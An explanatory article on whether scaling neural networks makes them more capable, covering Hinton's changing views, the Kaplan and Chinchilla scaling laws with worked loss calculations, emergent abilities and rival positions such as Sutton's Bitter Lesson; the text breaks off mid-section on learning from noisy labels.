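# Does making neural networks bigger make them more capable? Geoffrey Hinton's view and its rivals

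## Network size, training data and computing power: the basic relations

Geoffrey Hinton is a computer scientist who has worked on artificial neural networks since the 1970s and shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. He holds that most of the progress in artificial intelligence (AI) came from making these networks bigger, with the data and computing power to match, and that new designs helped less. The general idea is called the scaling hypothesis. The 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* sets out its strong form, which is that intelligence is just simple units and simple learning rules applied to varied experience at a large enough scale. The essay was a response to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI with 117 times as many parameters as its predecessor. GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input, although its developers had trained it only to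 predict text. Several prominent researchers, including LeCun, reject the hypothesis, but they disagree about what is missing. Both camps draw on the same measurements of how a network's performance relates to its size, data and computing power.

### How a network learns

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through many steps of simple arithmetic. Its units, called neurons, are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum on, often after replacing a negative sum with zero. The weights are parameters, and a network's size is its number of parameters.

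At the start the parameters are random and the output is noise. Training requires a loss, a number that measures how bad the output is. Take a network with a single weight w that predicts y as w times x. With w = 1 and x = 2 it predicts 2; if the right answer is 6, the squared error is 16. Calculus gives the slope of that error with respect to w, here −16, so raising w slightly will lower the error. Subtracting 0.05 times the slope from w moves it to 1.8 and cuts the error to 5.76. This method is called gradient descent. In a network with billions of parameters, the hard part is computing all the slopes efficiently. Backpropagation does this by starting from the loss and working backwards through the layers, computing for every parameter how much a small change would alter the loss. Then all the parameters move one small step, and the process repeats with fresh examples.

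In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton call it very surprising that something so simple works so well with large training sets and huge amounts of computation. They also think that more than the parameter count matters. Depth is a key ingredient, they say, because deep networks often generalise better than shallow ones with the same number of parameters.

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. Developers average the loss over enormous amounts of text, which nobody has to label because it already contains the correct next tokens. Nearly all such models use the transformer, an architecture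 built around an operation called attention. At each position in the text, the network scores how relevant the other positions are to the current one, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information stored at those positions. This lets the network use information from a noun when it processes a pronoun that refers to it.

### Five things called scaling

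People use "scaling" for at least five different things. They may mean more parameters, or more training data, or more pretraining compute, which is the total arithmetic spent while the model learns to predict text. These three are tied together. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token on the way forward through the network, and about twice that on the way back. That makes six operations:

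training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A network of 70 billion parameters that trains on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore needs about 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

The fourth meaning is more reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks after pretraining and training adjusts its parameters based on a score. Reinforcement learning has its own scaling curves, which matter for Richard Sutton's objection that systems must learn from their own experience. The fifth is more computing per answer, for example by having the model write out long intermediate reasoning. This leaves the parameters unchanged. Each generated token takes about two operations per parameter, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning take about a hundred times as much computing as a 100-token reply.

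The five factors interact. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reported that prompting a model to reason step by step beat ordinary prompting only once models had been trained with around 10²³ operations. Extra computing per answer helped little until a model had enough pretraining. The laws below cover only parameters, data and pretraining compute.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

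Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. The loss fell as a power law in size, data and compute, as long as the other two were plentiful. Doubling the parameters reduced the loss by about 5%. The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude without visibly bending. The network's shape hardly mattered, since varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 raised the loss only slightly. This is good evidence that scale matters more than shape, but it doesn't show how scale compares with design choices the team didn't vary.

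"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) found diminishing returns when either model size or training data grows while the other stays fixed. It still favoured size, recommending that developers with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers largely followed this advice. By early 2022 GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, and each had trained on about 300 billion tokens.

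Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and concluded instead that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, both should increase by a factor of about 3.2. By this rule, Gopher was about four times too large for the compute used to train it. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher.

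Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly everything tested, despite being a quarter the size. On MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%; it was ahead in 51 subjects and behind in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, it averaged 65.1% against 54.4%. The comparison is imperfect because the two models also used different optimisers (the rules for taking gradient steps), and it covers only one pair of large runs. Still, the result rules out the crudest reading of Hinton's view, that parameters alone determine capability. It is compatible with the reading in which size, data and compute grow together.

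Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their runs in a formula for the loss L of a network with N parameters and D training tokens:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the network's finite size, and the third is the loss added by the finite amount of training data. The constants were E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, a = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and b = 0.2849. They describe one dataset and one training recipe from 2022, so they cannot be used to predict the loss of a current model.

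For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest where a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b, the point at which one per cent more parameters reduces the loss as much as one per cent more tokens. With the constants above, this condition gives about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20, in line with two other methods in the same paper. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from the colours of the dots in a published figure and found that the fitting program had stopped too early, which one of the lead researchers confirmed. Rounding in the printed constants had made the mismatch worse. Their refit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. With these values, the two sides of the condition are 0.028 and 0.027 for Chinchilla, so the model is almost exactly at the optimum.

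The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter has held up. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the parameter counts in the original paper were ambiguous by up to 15%, but found that the ratio barely changed whichever count they used.

Other researchers have explained why Kaplan's team favoured size so strongly. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute this to two choices: leaving out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, and using small models, where embeddings are a large share of the total. When they applied both choices to simulated Chinchilla data, they got nearly Kaplan's answer. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reran the experiments and point to the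 computation used by the last layer, the length of the warm-up phase and optimiser settings that should have changed with size. The two explanations partly overlap, and both papers agree with Chinchilla.

Developers often depart from the ratio on purpose, because it minimises loss for a given training budget without accounting for the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers train small models far past 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheap to use. A model's parameter count is therefore a poor guide to the resources used to train it.

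### What happens when only the network grows

The table starts from Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It applies the formula as the network grows tenfold, a hundredfold and without limit on the same data, and then as size and data both grow tenfold. The size and data terms use Hoffmann and colleagues' constants; the last column repeats the sum with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants.

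| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Size term | Data term | Loss (2022 constants) | Loss (2024 refit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.039 | 0.142 | 1.875 | 1.929 |
| 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.018 | 0.142 | 1.854 | 1.909 |
| unlimited | 1.4 trillion | unlimited | 0 | 0.142 | 1.836 | 1.892 |
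| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.039 | 0.074 | 1.806 | 1.886 |

With the 2022 constants and training data held fixed, the first tenfold increase in size lowers the loss by 0.046 and the second by 0.021. All further growth in size can lower it by only another 0.018, because the loss cannot fall below E plus the data term, which stays the same. Raising size and data tenfold each takes the same compute as raising size a hundredfold, but it brings the loss below the limit for growth in size alone. The refit gives the same ordering, with a much smaller difference.

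Differences this small can matter. The formula predicts a loss of 1.967 for Gopher, only 0.046 higher than for Chinchilla, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. So the first tenfold increase in size is worth having even if the training data stays the same.

A larger network also learns more from each token. Using the 2022 constants, a network with 700 billion parameters would match Chinchilla's loss after about 0.5 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Increasing a network's size can therefore make up for having less data, up to a point, but it takes much more compute.

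The bottom rows are less reliable because the formula is weakest where size and data are badly out of balance. Besiroglu and colleagues dropped five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because the losses in those runs were far above the trend, and the 7-trillion-parameter row has only 0.2 tokens per parameter. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) traced errors of several per cent to the way the formula adds the two penalties, which implies that the benefit of more data does not depend on the network's size. They found that extra data helps larger networks more, so they raise the sum of the penalties to a fitted power. This version still has a floor, because even an unlimited network does not remove the data penalty.

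Long extrapolations are a bigger worry. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the formula in the usual way to four published sets of training runs, then looked for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. They extended these rival fits to 300 times the largest training compute in the data. The resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a similar weakness with DeepMind's original data. The formula describes the full set of runs well, but its predictions of high-compute runs from low-compute ones get worse as the gap in compute widens. The direction of the effect is much more certain than any numerical prediction several orders of magnitude beyond the data.

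The height of the floor also depends on more than the text. B and b describe what this kind of network, trained in this way, learns from each token, and a better learning method could lower both penalties. Hoffmann and colleagues never showed a model the same text twice, so their formula doesn't cover the effect of repetition. Both points matter if the supply of text is running short, as Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's, argues.

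### From loss to abilities

Developers value a low loss for the abilities that come with it, but the formula contains no term for arithmetic, translation or programming, so researchers have to measure separately how such abilities follow from loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data and found that task performance followed a simple predictable trend in only 39% of cases. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that performance on some tasks stops improving as models grow, and on a few it gets worse, while the average over many tasks changes smoothly. The relation between loss and ability is more regular when the training data stays the same. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite evidence that models with equal loss then have equal abilities, even across different architectures. That regularity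 helps a developer compare designs, but it doesn't show in advance which abilities a given loss will bring.

Researchers disagree most sharply about abilities that seem to appear suddenly. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication until about 2 × 10²² training operations, at 13 billion parameters, and then their scores jumped. In another of their cases, which bears directly on Hinton's view, GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the cause was its design, which reads text only from left to right. Google's PaLM later passed the test with the same basic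 design and 540 billion parameters.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues called such jumps a mirage produced by all-or-nothing scoring. If an answer is ten tokens long and counts only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right half the time scores 0.1%. At 80% per token it scores 11%, and at 95% it scores 60%, so steady improvement per token can look like a sudden jump in the score. Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this when they found that, on six of their tasks, the loss was already improving in small models that scored near chance. But they also saw jumps on multiple-choice tests, where answer length cannot explain them.

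Newer work suggests that both sides were partly right. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers to add long numbers. They repeated the training hundreds of times at each size, changing only the random starting point. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, separating runs that had learned to add numbers longer than those in training from runs that had not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, while the most common result jumped. The clusters remained when the team replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure, so the scoring cannot be the whole explanation.

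The same split appeared in a real language model with half a billion parameters, but that experiment reset and retrained the upper layer instead of starting from scratch, so the evidence for large models is indirect. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) adds a mechanism from models of 14 to 410 million parameters. An ability appears abruptly during training when the network acquires a particular pattern of attention that the task needs, and the timing varies with the random start. If this carries over to the largest models, of which developers usually train only one copy, a forecaster could predict the loss exactly and still be wrong about whether that copy has a given skill.

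## What Hinton claims about scale, and how his view changed

For most of his career, Hinton looked for better ways for networks to learn, and he was suspicious of the advice to simply build larger ones. His dated statements show that he changed his mind late, and that his view is more qualified than the belief in size alone that people often quote him as holding. He did not get this view from scaling laws.

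### The 1980s, in hindsight

In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed in *Nature* that backpropagation could teach a network useful internal representations. One of their examples was a tiny language model. Hinton broke some family trees into 112 statements, each made of a person, a relationship and a second person. The network learned from 104 of them to predict the last item from the first two, and he kept the other eight for testing. It described each person with six numbers, which came to represent features such as nationality and generation, although nobody had supplied those categories. Hinton told the computer scientist Tom Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning* that he and his colleagues thought at the time that they had solved everything. He now thinks they had, and has said that networks worked badly in the 1980s only because computers were slow and datasets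 were small.

Hinton made this diagnosis in hindsight, since he also told Mitchell that they did not realise at the time that this was the main problem. There is good evidence for it. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues trained plain layered networks with ordinary backpropagation, a method from the 1980s, on new hardware. They used graphics processors (GPUs), chips made for video games that also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. With many neurons and a large supply of distorted copies of the training images, they got the error on a standard test of handwritten digits down to 0.35%.

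The order in which networks succeeded also fits this view. They began to beat rival methods at speech recognition in 2009, when speech researchers already had millions of examples thanks to a project of the American defence research agency DARPA. Image researchers had no comparable collection until Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators assembled ImageNet, which has more than a million labelled pictures, and networks beat rival methods at image recognition in 2012. Hinton points out that speech is also the easier problem, so the amount of data may not be the only reason networks succeeded there first.

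Still, "only" is an overstatement. Bengio and colleagues describe how the first successful deep networks relied on preliminary layer-by-layer training until researchers replaced each neuron's smooth response curve with one that sets negative sums to zero. That change needs no extra computing, and someone could have made it in 1986. Hinton counts such things among the "little problems".

At the time, Hinton withdrew as an author of the books in which Rumelhart and others presented backpropagation, because he had decided that Boltzmann machines, networks with a different and more elegant learning rule, were the future. His expectations about hardware help to explain why he bet on a cleverer method instead of waiting for faster machines. In Sana's *Rethinking AI's power and limits*, a conversation with the AI company's founder, Joel Hellermark, he recalled thinking that computers might get 100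 times faster, which would have made that bet reasonable. By his account, they got about a billion times faster.

### Sutskever's advice

Ilya Sutskever joined Hinton's group in Toronto as a student and kept telling him that bigger networks would work better. In 2011 the two of them and James Martens, another graduate student, trained a recurrent network on Wikipedia to predict the next character. A recurrent network reads text one symbol at a time and carries a running summary forward. After five days of training on eight GPUs, this one could spell, close brackets and write fairly grammatical sentences that meant almost nothing. Hinton told Sana that they were amazed at how well it worked but could never quite believe that it understood anything.

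OpenAI later trained GPT-3 on essentially the same task, with far more computation. Training GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ operations, while eight GPUs from the earlier period could do only about 4 × 10¹⁸ in five days, even at full speed.

Sutskever also saw that a neural network could win the annual ImageNet competition. Hinton told Mitchell that he didn't really want to work on it himself. Sutskever prepared the data to make the job easy for Alex Krizhevsky, a third member of the group. Krizhevsky wrote exceptionally fast code and ran it on two GPUs in his bedroom. An answer counted as an error if the right label wasn't among the system's five best guesses. The best existing systems had levelled off at an error rate of about 25%, and Krizhevsky's network, which had 60 million parameters, reduced it to 15 or 16%.

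Scale and Hinton's ideas both contributed to that result. Hinton suggested the neurons that set negative sums to zero, training on shifted patches of each picture, and dropout, which silences a random half of the neurons at each training step so that they cannot depend on one another too closely. He says dropout helped by about one per cent, when the whole margin was around ten points. Bengio and colleagues give most of the credit to Li's dataset and Krizhevsky's use of several GPUs, and describe the network as basically the kind LeCun had been developing for many years.

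So the win suggests that scale mattered more than novelty, but the network also had built-in structure. It used LeCun's design, the convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors at every position in a picture. This builds in the assumption that a cat in the corner looks like a cat in the middle.

### 2020 and 2021: breakthroughs, and also scale

When GPT-3 appeared in 2020, Hinton joked on Twitter that the answer to life, the universe and everything was 4.398 trillion parameters. That number is 2 to the power of 42, and 42 is the answer in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, so people who miss the reference can mistake the joke for a forecast.

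He gave his serious answer that October, in an interview that MIT Technology Review published in November as *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2020). Deep learning, he said, was "going to be able to do everything", but only after "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs". He gave the transformer as an example and wanted many more like it, particularly on how large patterns of neural activity could carry out reasoning. He said the field also needed "a massive increase in scale", in both network size and data, because GPT-3 was still tiny compared with the brain. His claim was therefore about deep learning as a family of methods, which train many-layered networks by adjusting their connections. He did not expect the networks of 2020 to be able to do everything just by getting bigger.

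The 2021 Turing lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*, put more weight on the limits of scale. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton expected the enormous scaling effort then under way to improve existing systems a lot, but they named three deficiencies that scaling alone could not overcome.

Neural networks need a great many examples or trials to learn from labels or rewards, because each one carries little information. A label that picks one of N categories carries at most log₂(N) bits, which is about 10 bits for the thousand categories of ImageNet, and a reward in reinforcement learning carries only a few. A person, by contrast, can learn to drive with a few hours of practice. Training networks to predict hidden parts of text, sound or video reduces this problem, because the data itself provides much more information.

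Another was fragility when conditions change. Machine learning theory mostly assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. But the world keeps changing, partly because people and other agents act on it, and Bengio and colleagues observed that even the best systems tend to do worse outside the laboratory.

The last was deliberate thought. Networks did best at perception and at what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls system 1 tasks, which people do quickly and without effort. Deep learning was at an early stage on system 2 tasks, which need a conscious sequence of steps.

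Hinton signed this list with Bengio and LeCun, who had their own research programmes to promote, so it is hard to tell how strongly he believed each item. The item about reasoning matches what he had said in October, but it has held up worst of the three. By May 2026 Hinton was telling an audience with delight that an AI system had just proved a theorem of Paul Erdős's. The list was about scaling *alone*, and developers had since added reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, so the proof doesn't refute it. Sutskever still thinks the other two items are close to the central problem.

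### The reversal of April 2024

Hinton's clearest statement that he had changed his mind came in his conversation with Hellermark, which Sana recorded in London in April 2024. Hellermark suggested that the big change over the years had been in scale as well as algorithms. Hinton replied that Sutskever had always preached making networks bigger, which Hinton had considered "a bit of a copout" because the field would need new ideas too. He now said of Sutskever, "It turns out he was basically right." Hinton said that new ideas had helped, and transformers had helped a lot, but that the scale of the data and computation was what really mattered. He thought that more data and computation would have solved many of the problems his group had attacked with clever ideas.

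Hinton was recalling his earlier opinion here, but the 2020 interview supports his recollection, because in it he put breakthroughs first and scale second. By 2024 he had reversed that order.

In 2024, Hinton credited data and computation and didn't mention the number of parameters, whereas Sutskever's slogan was about making networks bigger. Chinchilla outperformed the larger Gopher, which is a problem for the view that size alone matters but is consistent with Hinton's explanation.

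Hinton's claim was about past progress. In the same conversation he called the absence of fast weights (connection strengths that change quickly and then fade) one of the biggest gaps between artificial networks and the brain. He agreed that self-play, the method by which DeepMind's AlphaGo improved at Go by playing against itself, might well be another missing component, though he didn't think it entirely necessary. So he had changed his explanation of past progress much more than his list of what remained to be done. He offered no measurements to support the new explanation, only his judgement as someone who had watched the field for fifty years and had previously backed the opposing view.

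### Statements since then

In November 2025 Sutskever said that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research. Hinton only partly agreed. Around the turn of 2026 he told *Business Insider* that scaling might not be over, but he still treated the architecture as an open question. At the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, he and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, discussed moving beyond the transformer (Jacobs, 2025, *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation*).

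Hinton gave a fuller argument on stage in New York in late May 2026, this time about data, which many people expect to be the first resource to run out. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* that Hinton thinks language models can get "hugely smarter without a lot more data". In his account, a model reasons from claims it already treats as true and reaches a conclusion that contradicts another of them, and the contradiction then serves as a training signal. Suppose a model's answers imply that a bridge opened in 1890, that its engineer attended the opening, and that the engineer died in 1885. At least one of these claims is false, and discovering that takes computation but no new text.

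He had outlined the same idea in 2024 by comparing it to AlphaGo, which makes a quick evaluation of a position, then plays out possible continuations and corrects the evaluation if they lead to a different result. He says Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agrees with him.

If the argument is right, a fixed supply of text limits how low the loss can go less strictly than DeepMind's formula implies, because a model could use computation to make some of its own training signal. But a contradiction shows only that something is wrong, not what. In Go the final score settles it, and in mathematics, the case Hinton relied on, a proof either holds or doesn't, but for the bridge somebody would have to look up the answer.

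In its highlights of the New York event, Workday, a software company, misread Hinton in the opposite direction from the usual misreading. It presented him as explaining why laboratories "must drop ubiquitous scaling", but the words it quoted were about choosing training text that shows a model decent behaviour, much as a parent chooses what a child reads. His complaint about the networks came later in the highlights: "What they're missing at present is fast weights."

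He has also kept looking for new methods himself. In an interview of 6 October 2026, he described talking to GPT about an idea for an algorithm that he had had 30 years earlier. According to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, GPT designed the experiment, ran the code and returned the results within minutes. A round of such work used to take him a week. Choosing the problem and judging what the results meant still depended on his experience.

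### Four separate claims

Hinton's position comes apart into four claims, and a person could accept some of them and reject the rest.

1. **Scale did most of the work.** This is a claim about history, and scale here means data and computation at least as much as the size of the network. The best support for it is that old methods began to work when researchers gave them more of both, as with the handwritten digits in 2010.

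2. **New ideas helped, but less.** Hinton told Mitchell that transformers had to come along "to make it really efficient". That phrase makes the credit harder to divide than it looks. If the value of an idea is that it lets a network make good use of a thousand times more computing, then the idea and the computing both get the credit for what follows, and neither would have achieved much without the other.

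3. **Learning needs little innate structure.** For decades statisticians, linguists and most AI researchers told Hinton that a big network with random starting weights could never learn anything complicated from data without innate knowledge or tight restrictions on its design. He told Sana that this was "completely wrong", and that Noam Chomsky's idea of language as something wired in from birth was "clearly nonsense". Language models do show that a general-purpose network *can* learn grammar from text. They are weaker evidence about children. By common estimates a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, and Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so innate structure might still be what makes up the difference. Hinton allows that the brain has a lot of innate structure and denies only that it needs any for things that are easy to learn.

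4. **More scale will bring more reasoning.** This is the only one of the four about the future, and it has had a mixed record since he made it. Hellermark asked in 2024 whether reasoning would come from feeding a model's thoughts back into it or from scaling up the model itself. Hinton's intuition was that models reason better as they grow. He also said that they would have to start correcting their first guesses by reasoning, as AlphaGo does. Five months later OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and which beat its predecessors by a wide margin in mathematics and programming. That is nearer to his second remark than to his first. It took more computing, but in new places, in reinforcement learning and in each answer, and somebody had to have the idea of putting it there.

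### Stronger views than Hinton's

Several well-known people go further than he does, for different reasons.

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, describes a pattern that he finds repeated over seventy years of AI research. Researchers build what they know about a problem into their program. This is satisfying and helps at first, but then progress stalls, and a general method that can use more computation overtakes it. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 mainly through massive search, to the dismay of those who had tried to capture how people understand chess. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs full of knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. The same thing later happened in Go and computer vision.

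Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan as if the computing available to them were fixed, when its price is falling exponentially. Over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, he argues, methods that can use more computing therefore outperform the others. He names two kinds of method that can do this, search and learning.

The robotics researcher Rodney Brooks replied within days that people had designed the convolutional network to handle objects appearing anywhere in a picture, so the systems Sutton held up as free of human ingenuity in fact relied on it. Sutton had mentioned convolution in the essay as one of the few assumptions that modern vision systems kept. A milder version of his lesson still holds, which is that researchers choosing between ideas should prefer those that keep producing gains as computing gets cheaper. Hinton's remark about transformers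 and efficiency fits that rule well.

Sutton doesn't use "The Bitter Lesson" to argue for building larger language models, though people often cite it for that purpose. His lesson is about computation and offers no support for imitating human text. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast episode, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence.

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, is more specific about the method. The weak version of the hypothesis is that general AI will need several important algorithms for different purposes, and that large amounts of computing will help researchers find and run them. The strong version is that general AI needs only one architecture that scales well. On this view, as networks of that kind grow, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to keep reducing the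 loss.

The argument for the strong version starts with how a language model lowers its loss. It first learns which letters and words are common, and then it learns grammar. After that, the easy gains are gone, and the remaining improvements are in places where the next word depends on who knows what in a story, or on whether a proof works. The model can predict those words better only by getting better at working such things out. These cases are rare, so each contributes little to the average loss, which would explain why a tiny improvement in loss can go with a large gain in ability. However, the fact that an ability would lower the loss doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. A network might keep improving by memorising more facts instead. Hinton agrees with much of this reasoning, but he has never endorsed the conclusion that one good architecture is enough.

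Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and one of the researchers behind Kaplan's scaling laws, has held what he calls the "big blob of compute" hypothesis since 2017, and restated it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. He thinks clever techniques don't matter very much and a few things do: raw computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and numerical stability during training. He could count reinforcement learning as another scalable objective, and so treat reasoning models as a continuation of the same trend, where others saw a change of method. That flexibility is a strength of the hypothesis but also a reason for caution, because "quality of data" and "an objective that can scale" can cover a good deal of human invention.

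Hassabis expressed a more careful view in December 2025. He said that developers must push the scaling of current systems to the maximum, because scaling will at the least be a key component of a general AI and could be the whole of it. Reporters emphasized the second possibility in their headlines. He also said he expected that one or two more breakthroughs as important as the transformer would be needed. Hinton held a similar view in 2020, though he thought more ideas were missing.

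## Hinton's reasons for expecting larger networks to be more capable

Hinton has given five arguments for expecting a lot from large neural networks. They concern what a network has to learn to predict text, whether it can do better than the people it learns from, and how it compares with a brain. They aren't equally strong, and some are better arguments for more data than for more parameters.

### Prediction as understanding

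Hinton agrees that language models, often dismissed as autocomplete, predict the next word, but he thinks that doing it well is far from trivial. Old autocomplete programs stored three-word sequences and counted how often each one occurred. After "fish and", such a program looked up the most common third word. A table of past sequences is no help with longer passages, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten words, and almost none of them has ever occurred.

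Hinton's argument to Sana starts with a text in which a question is followed by its answer. To predict the first word of the answer well, a model has to use the meaning of the question. Training rewards good predictions, so it pushes the model towards understanding the question, and further improvements in prediction should bring more understanding.

How much this proves depends on what "understand" means. For Hinton, understanding a sentence means turning its words into large sets of active features and knowing how those features interact to predict the features of the next word. In a StarTalk interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), his example was "cat", which activates features such as animate, furry and predator. "Dog" activates many of the same features. His family-tree network of the 1980s already worked this way, and in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial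 Lecture* of June 2025 he used it to show that a network can complete sentences it has never seen without storing any sentences.

This definition makes good prediction nearly the same as understanding, so a critic who thinks understanding cats requires some experience of cats will reject it. A more useful test is whether learning to predict makes a network represent things the text never states. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 50 million parameters on the written moves of human chess games. They gave it no rules and no board, but it learned to play at an amateur level. Its internal activity also grouped positions by which side was ahead, although the text contained only the moves and the final result. That doesn't prove the network used the grouping to choose its moves. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues had tested whether a network trained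 on the simpler game Othello used its internal record of the board. When they altered that record, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

One of Hinton's own examples counts against this argument. He says that many children of ten or eleven, when asked the age of the captain of a boat carrying 35 sheep, answer 35, because it is the only number in the problem and a plausible age. Models can make the same mistake, which he takes as a sign that they think much as people do. But the mistake also shows that a plausible next word can come from a shallow reading of the question. And if the training text contains many such answers, a model lowers its loss by predicting 35. Predicting human text better includes predicting human mistakes better, so the argument is strongest for text such as proofs and working programs, where the next word is usually the right one.

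### Compression

A language model has too few parameters to store its training text. DeepMind's Chinchilla had a loss of about 1.9, which is 2.8 bits per token. Its 1.4 trillion training tokens therefore contain about 3.9 trillion bits that the model could not predict. At 16 bits each, its 70 billion parameters can hold at most 1.1 trillion bits. The model has to lose some of the information or compress it, and one good way to compress it is to store what many facts have in common only once.

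Hinton's example is the question of why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. Most people have no answer, he told Sana, but GPT-4 replied that the energies and timescales are very different while the process is the same. A hotter heap generates heat faster, and more neutrons produce further neutrons faster. Both are chain reactions, in which the rate of growth is proportional to the amount already there:

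dN/dt = kN, so N(t) = N₀e^(kt)

Anyone who knows this formula needs only a starting amount N₀ and a growth rate k to describe each case, including the early stage of an epidemic. Hinton believes that GPT-4 compresses its knowledge in this way and, in doing so, has found hundreds of analogies that people have missed. He expects creativity to come from these analogies.

GPT-4's answer is weak evidence for this, because the model could have read the comparison somewhere or put it together from two separate descriptions when Hinton asked. Studies of models' internals give mixed evidence. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that when Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, some of the same internal features were active in all three languages. It shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did. This fits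 Hinton's argument well because it links shared structure to size.

However, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found in 2023 that models can often state a fact in only one direction. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. A network that had stored the relationship once, in a general form, could have answered in both directions.

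If a shortage of parameters forces a network to find what facts have in common, a larger network should be less likely to do so. Hinton had discussed a version of this puzzle in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022). He had trained a network with something like half a billion parameters on 60,000 handwritten digits. That was far more parameters than it needed to memorise them all, yet it still worked on new digits. He said this was because such a network quickly gets every training example right and then stops learning. He suspected that real regularities are easier for a network to fit than accidental ones, but said it would be very nice to understand why.

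If he is right, networks find shared structure because of how they learn, whether or not they are short of space. The argument for larger networks would then still hold, but compression would explain less. In practice, developers who follow the rule of 20 tokens per parameter keep the pressure to compress constant, because the data grows along with the network. The larger network then has many more facts in which to find shared structure.

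### Learning from wrong answers

Hinton told Sana about an experiment that shows a network can do better than the people it learns to imitate. He trained a network to recognise handwritten digits after making half of the training labels wrong. The wrong labels stayed the same throughout, so the network never saw the right answers for those images, but its error still fell to 5% or less.

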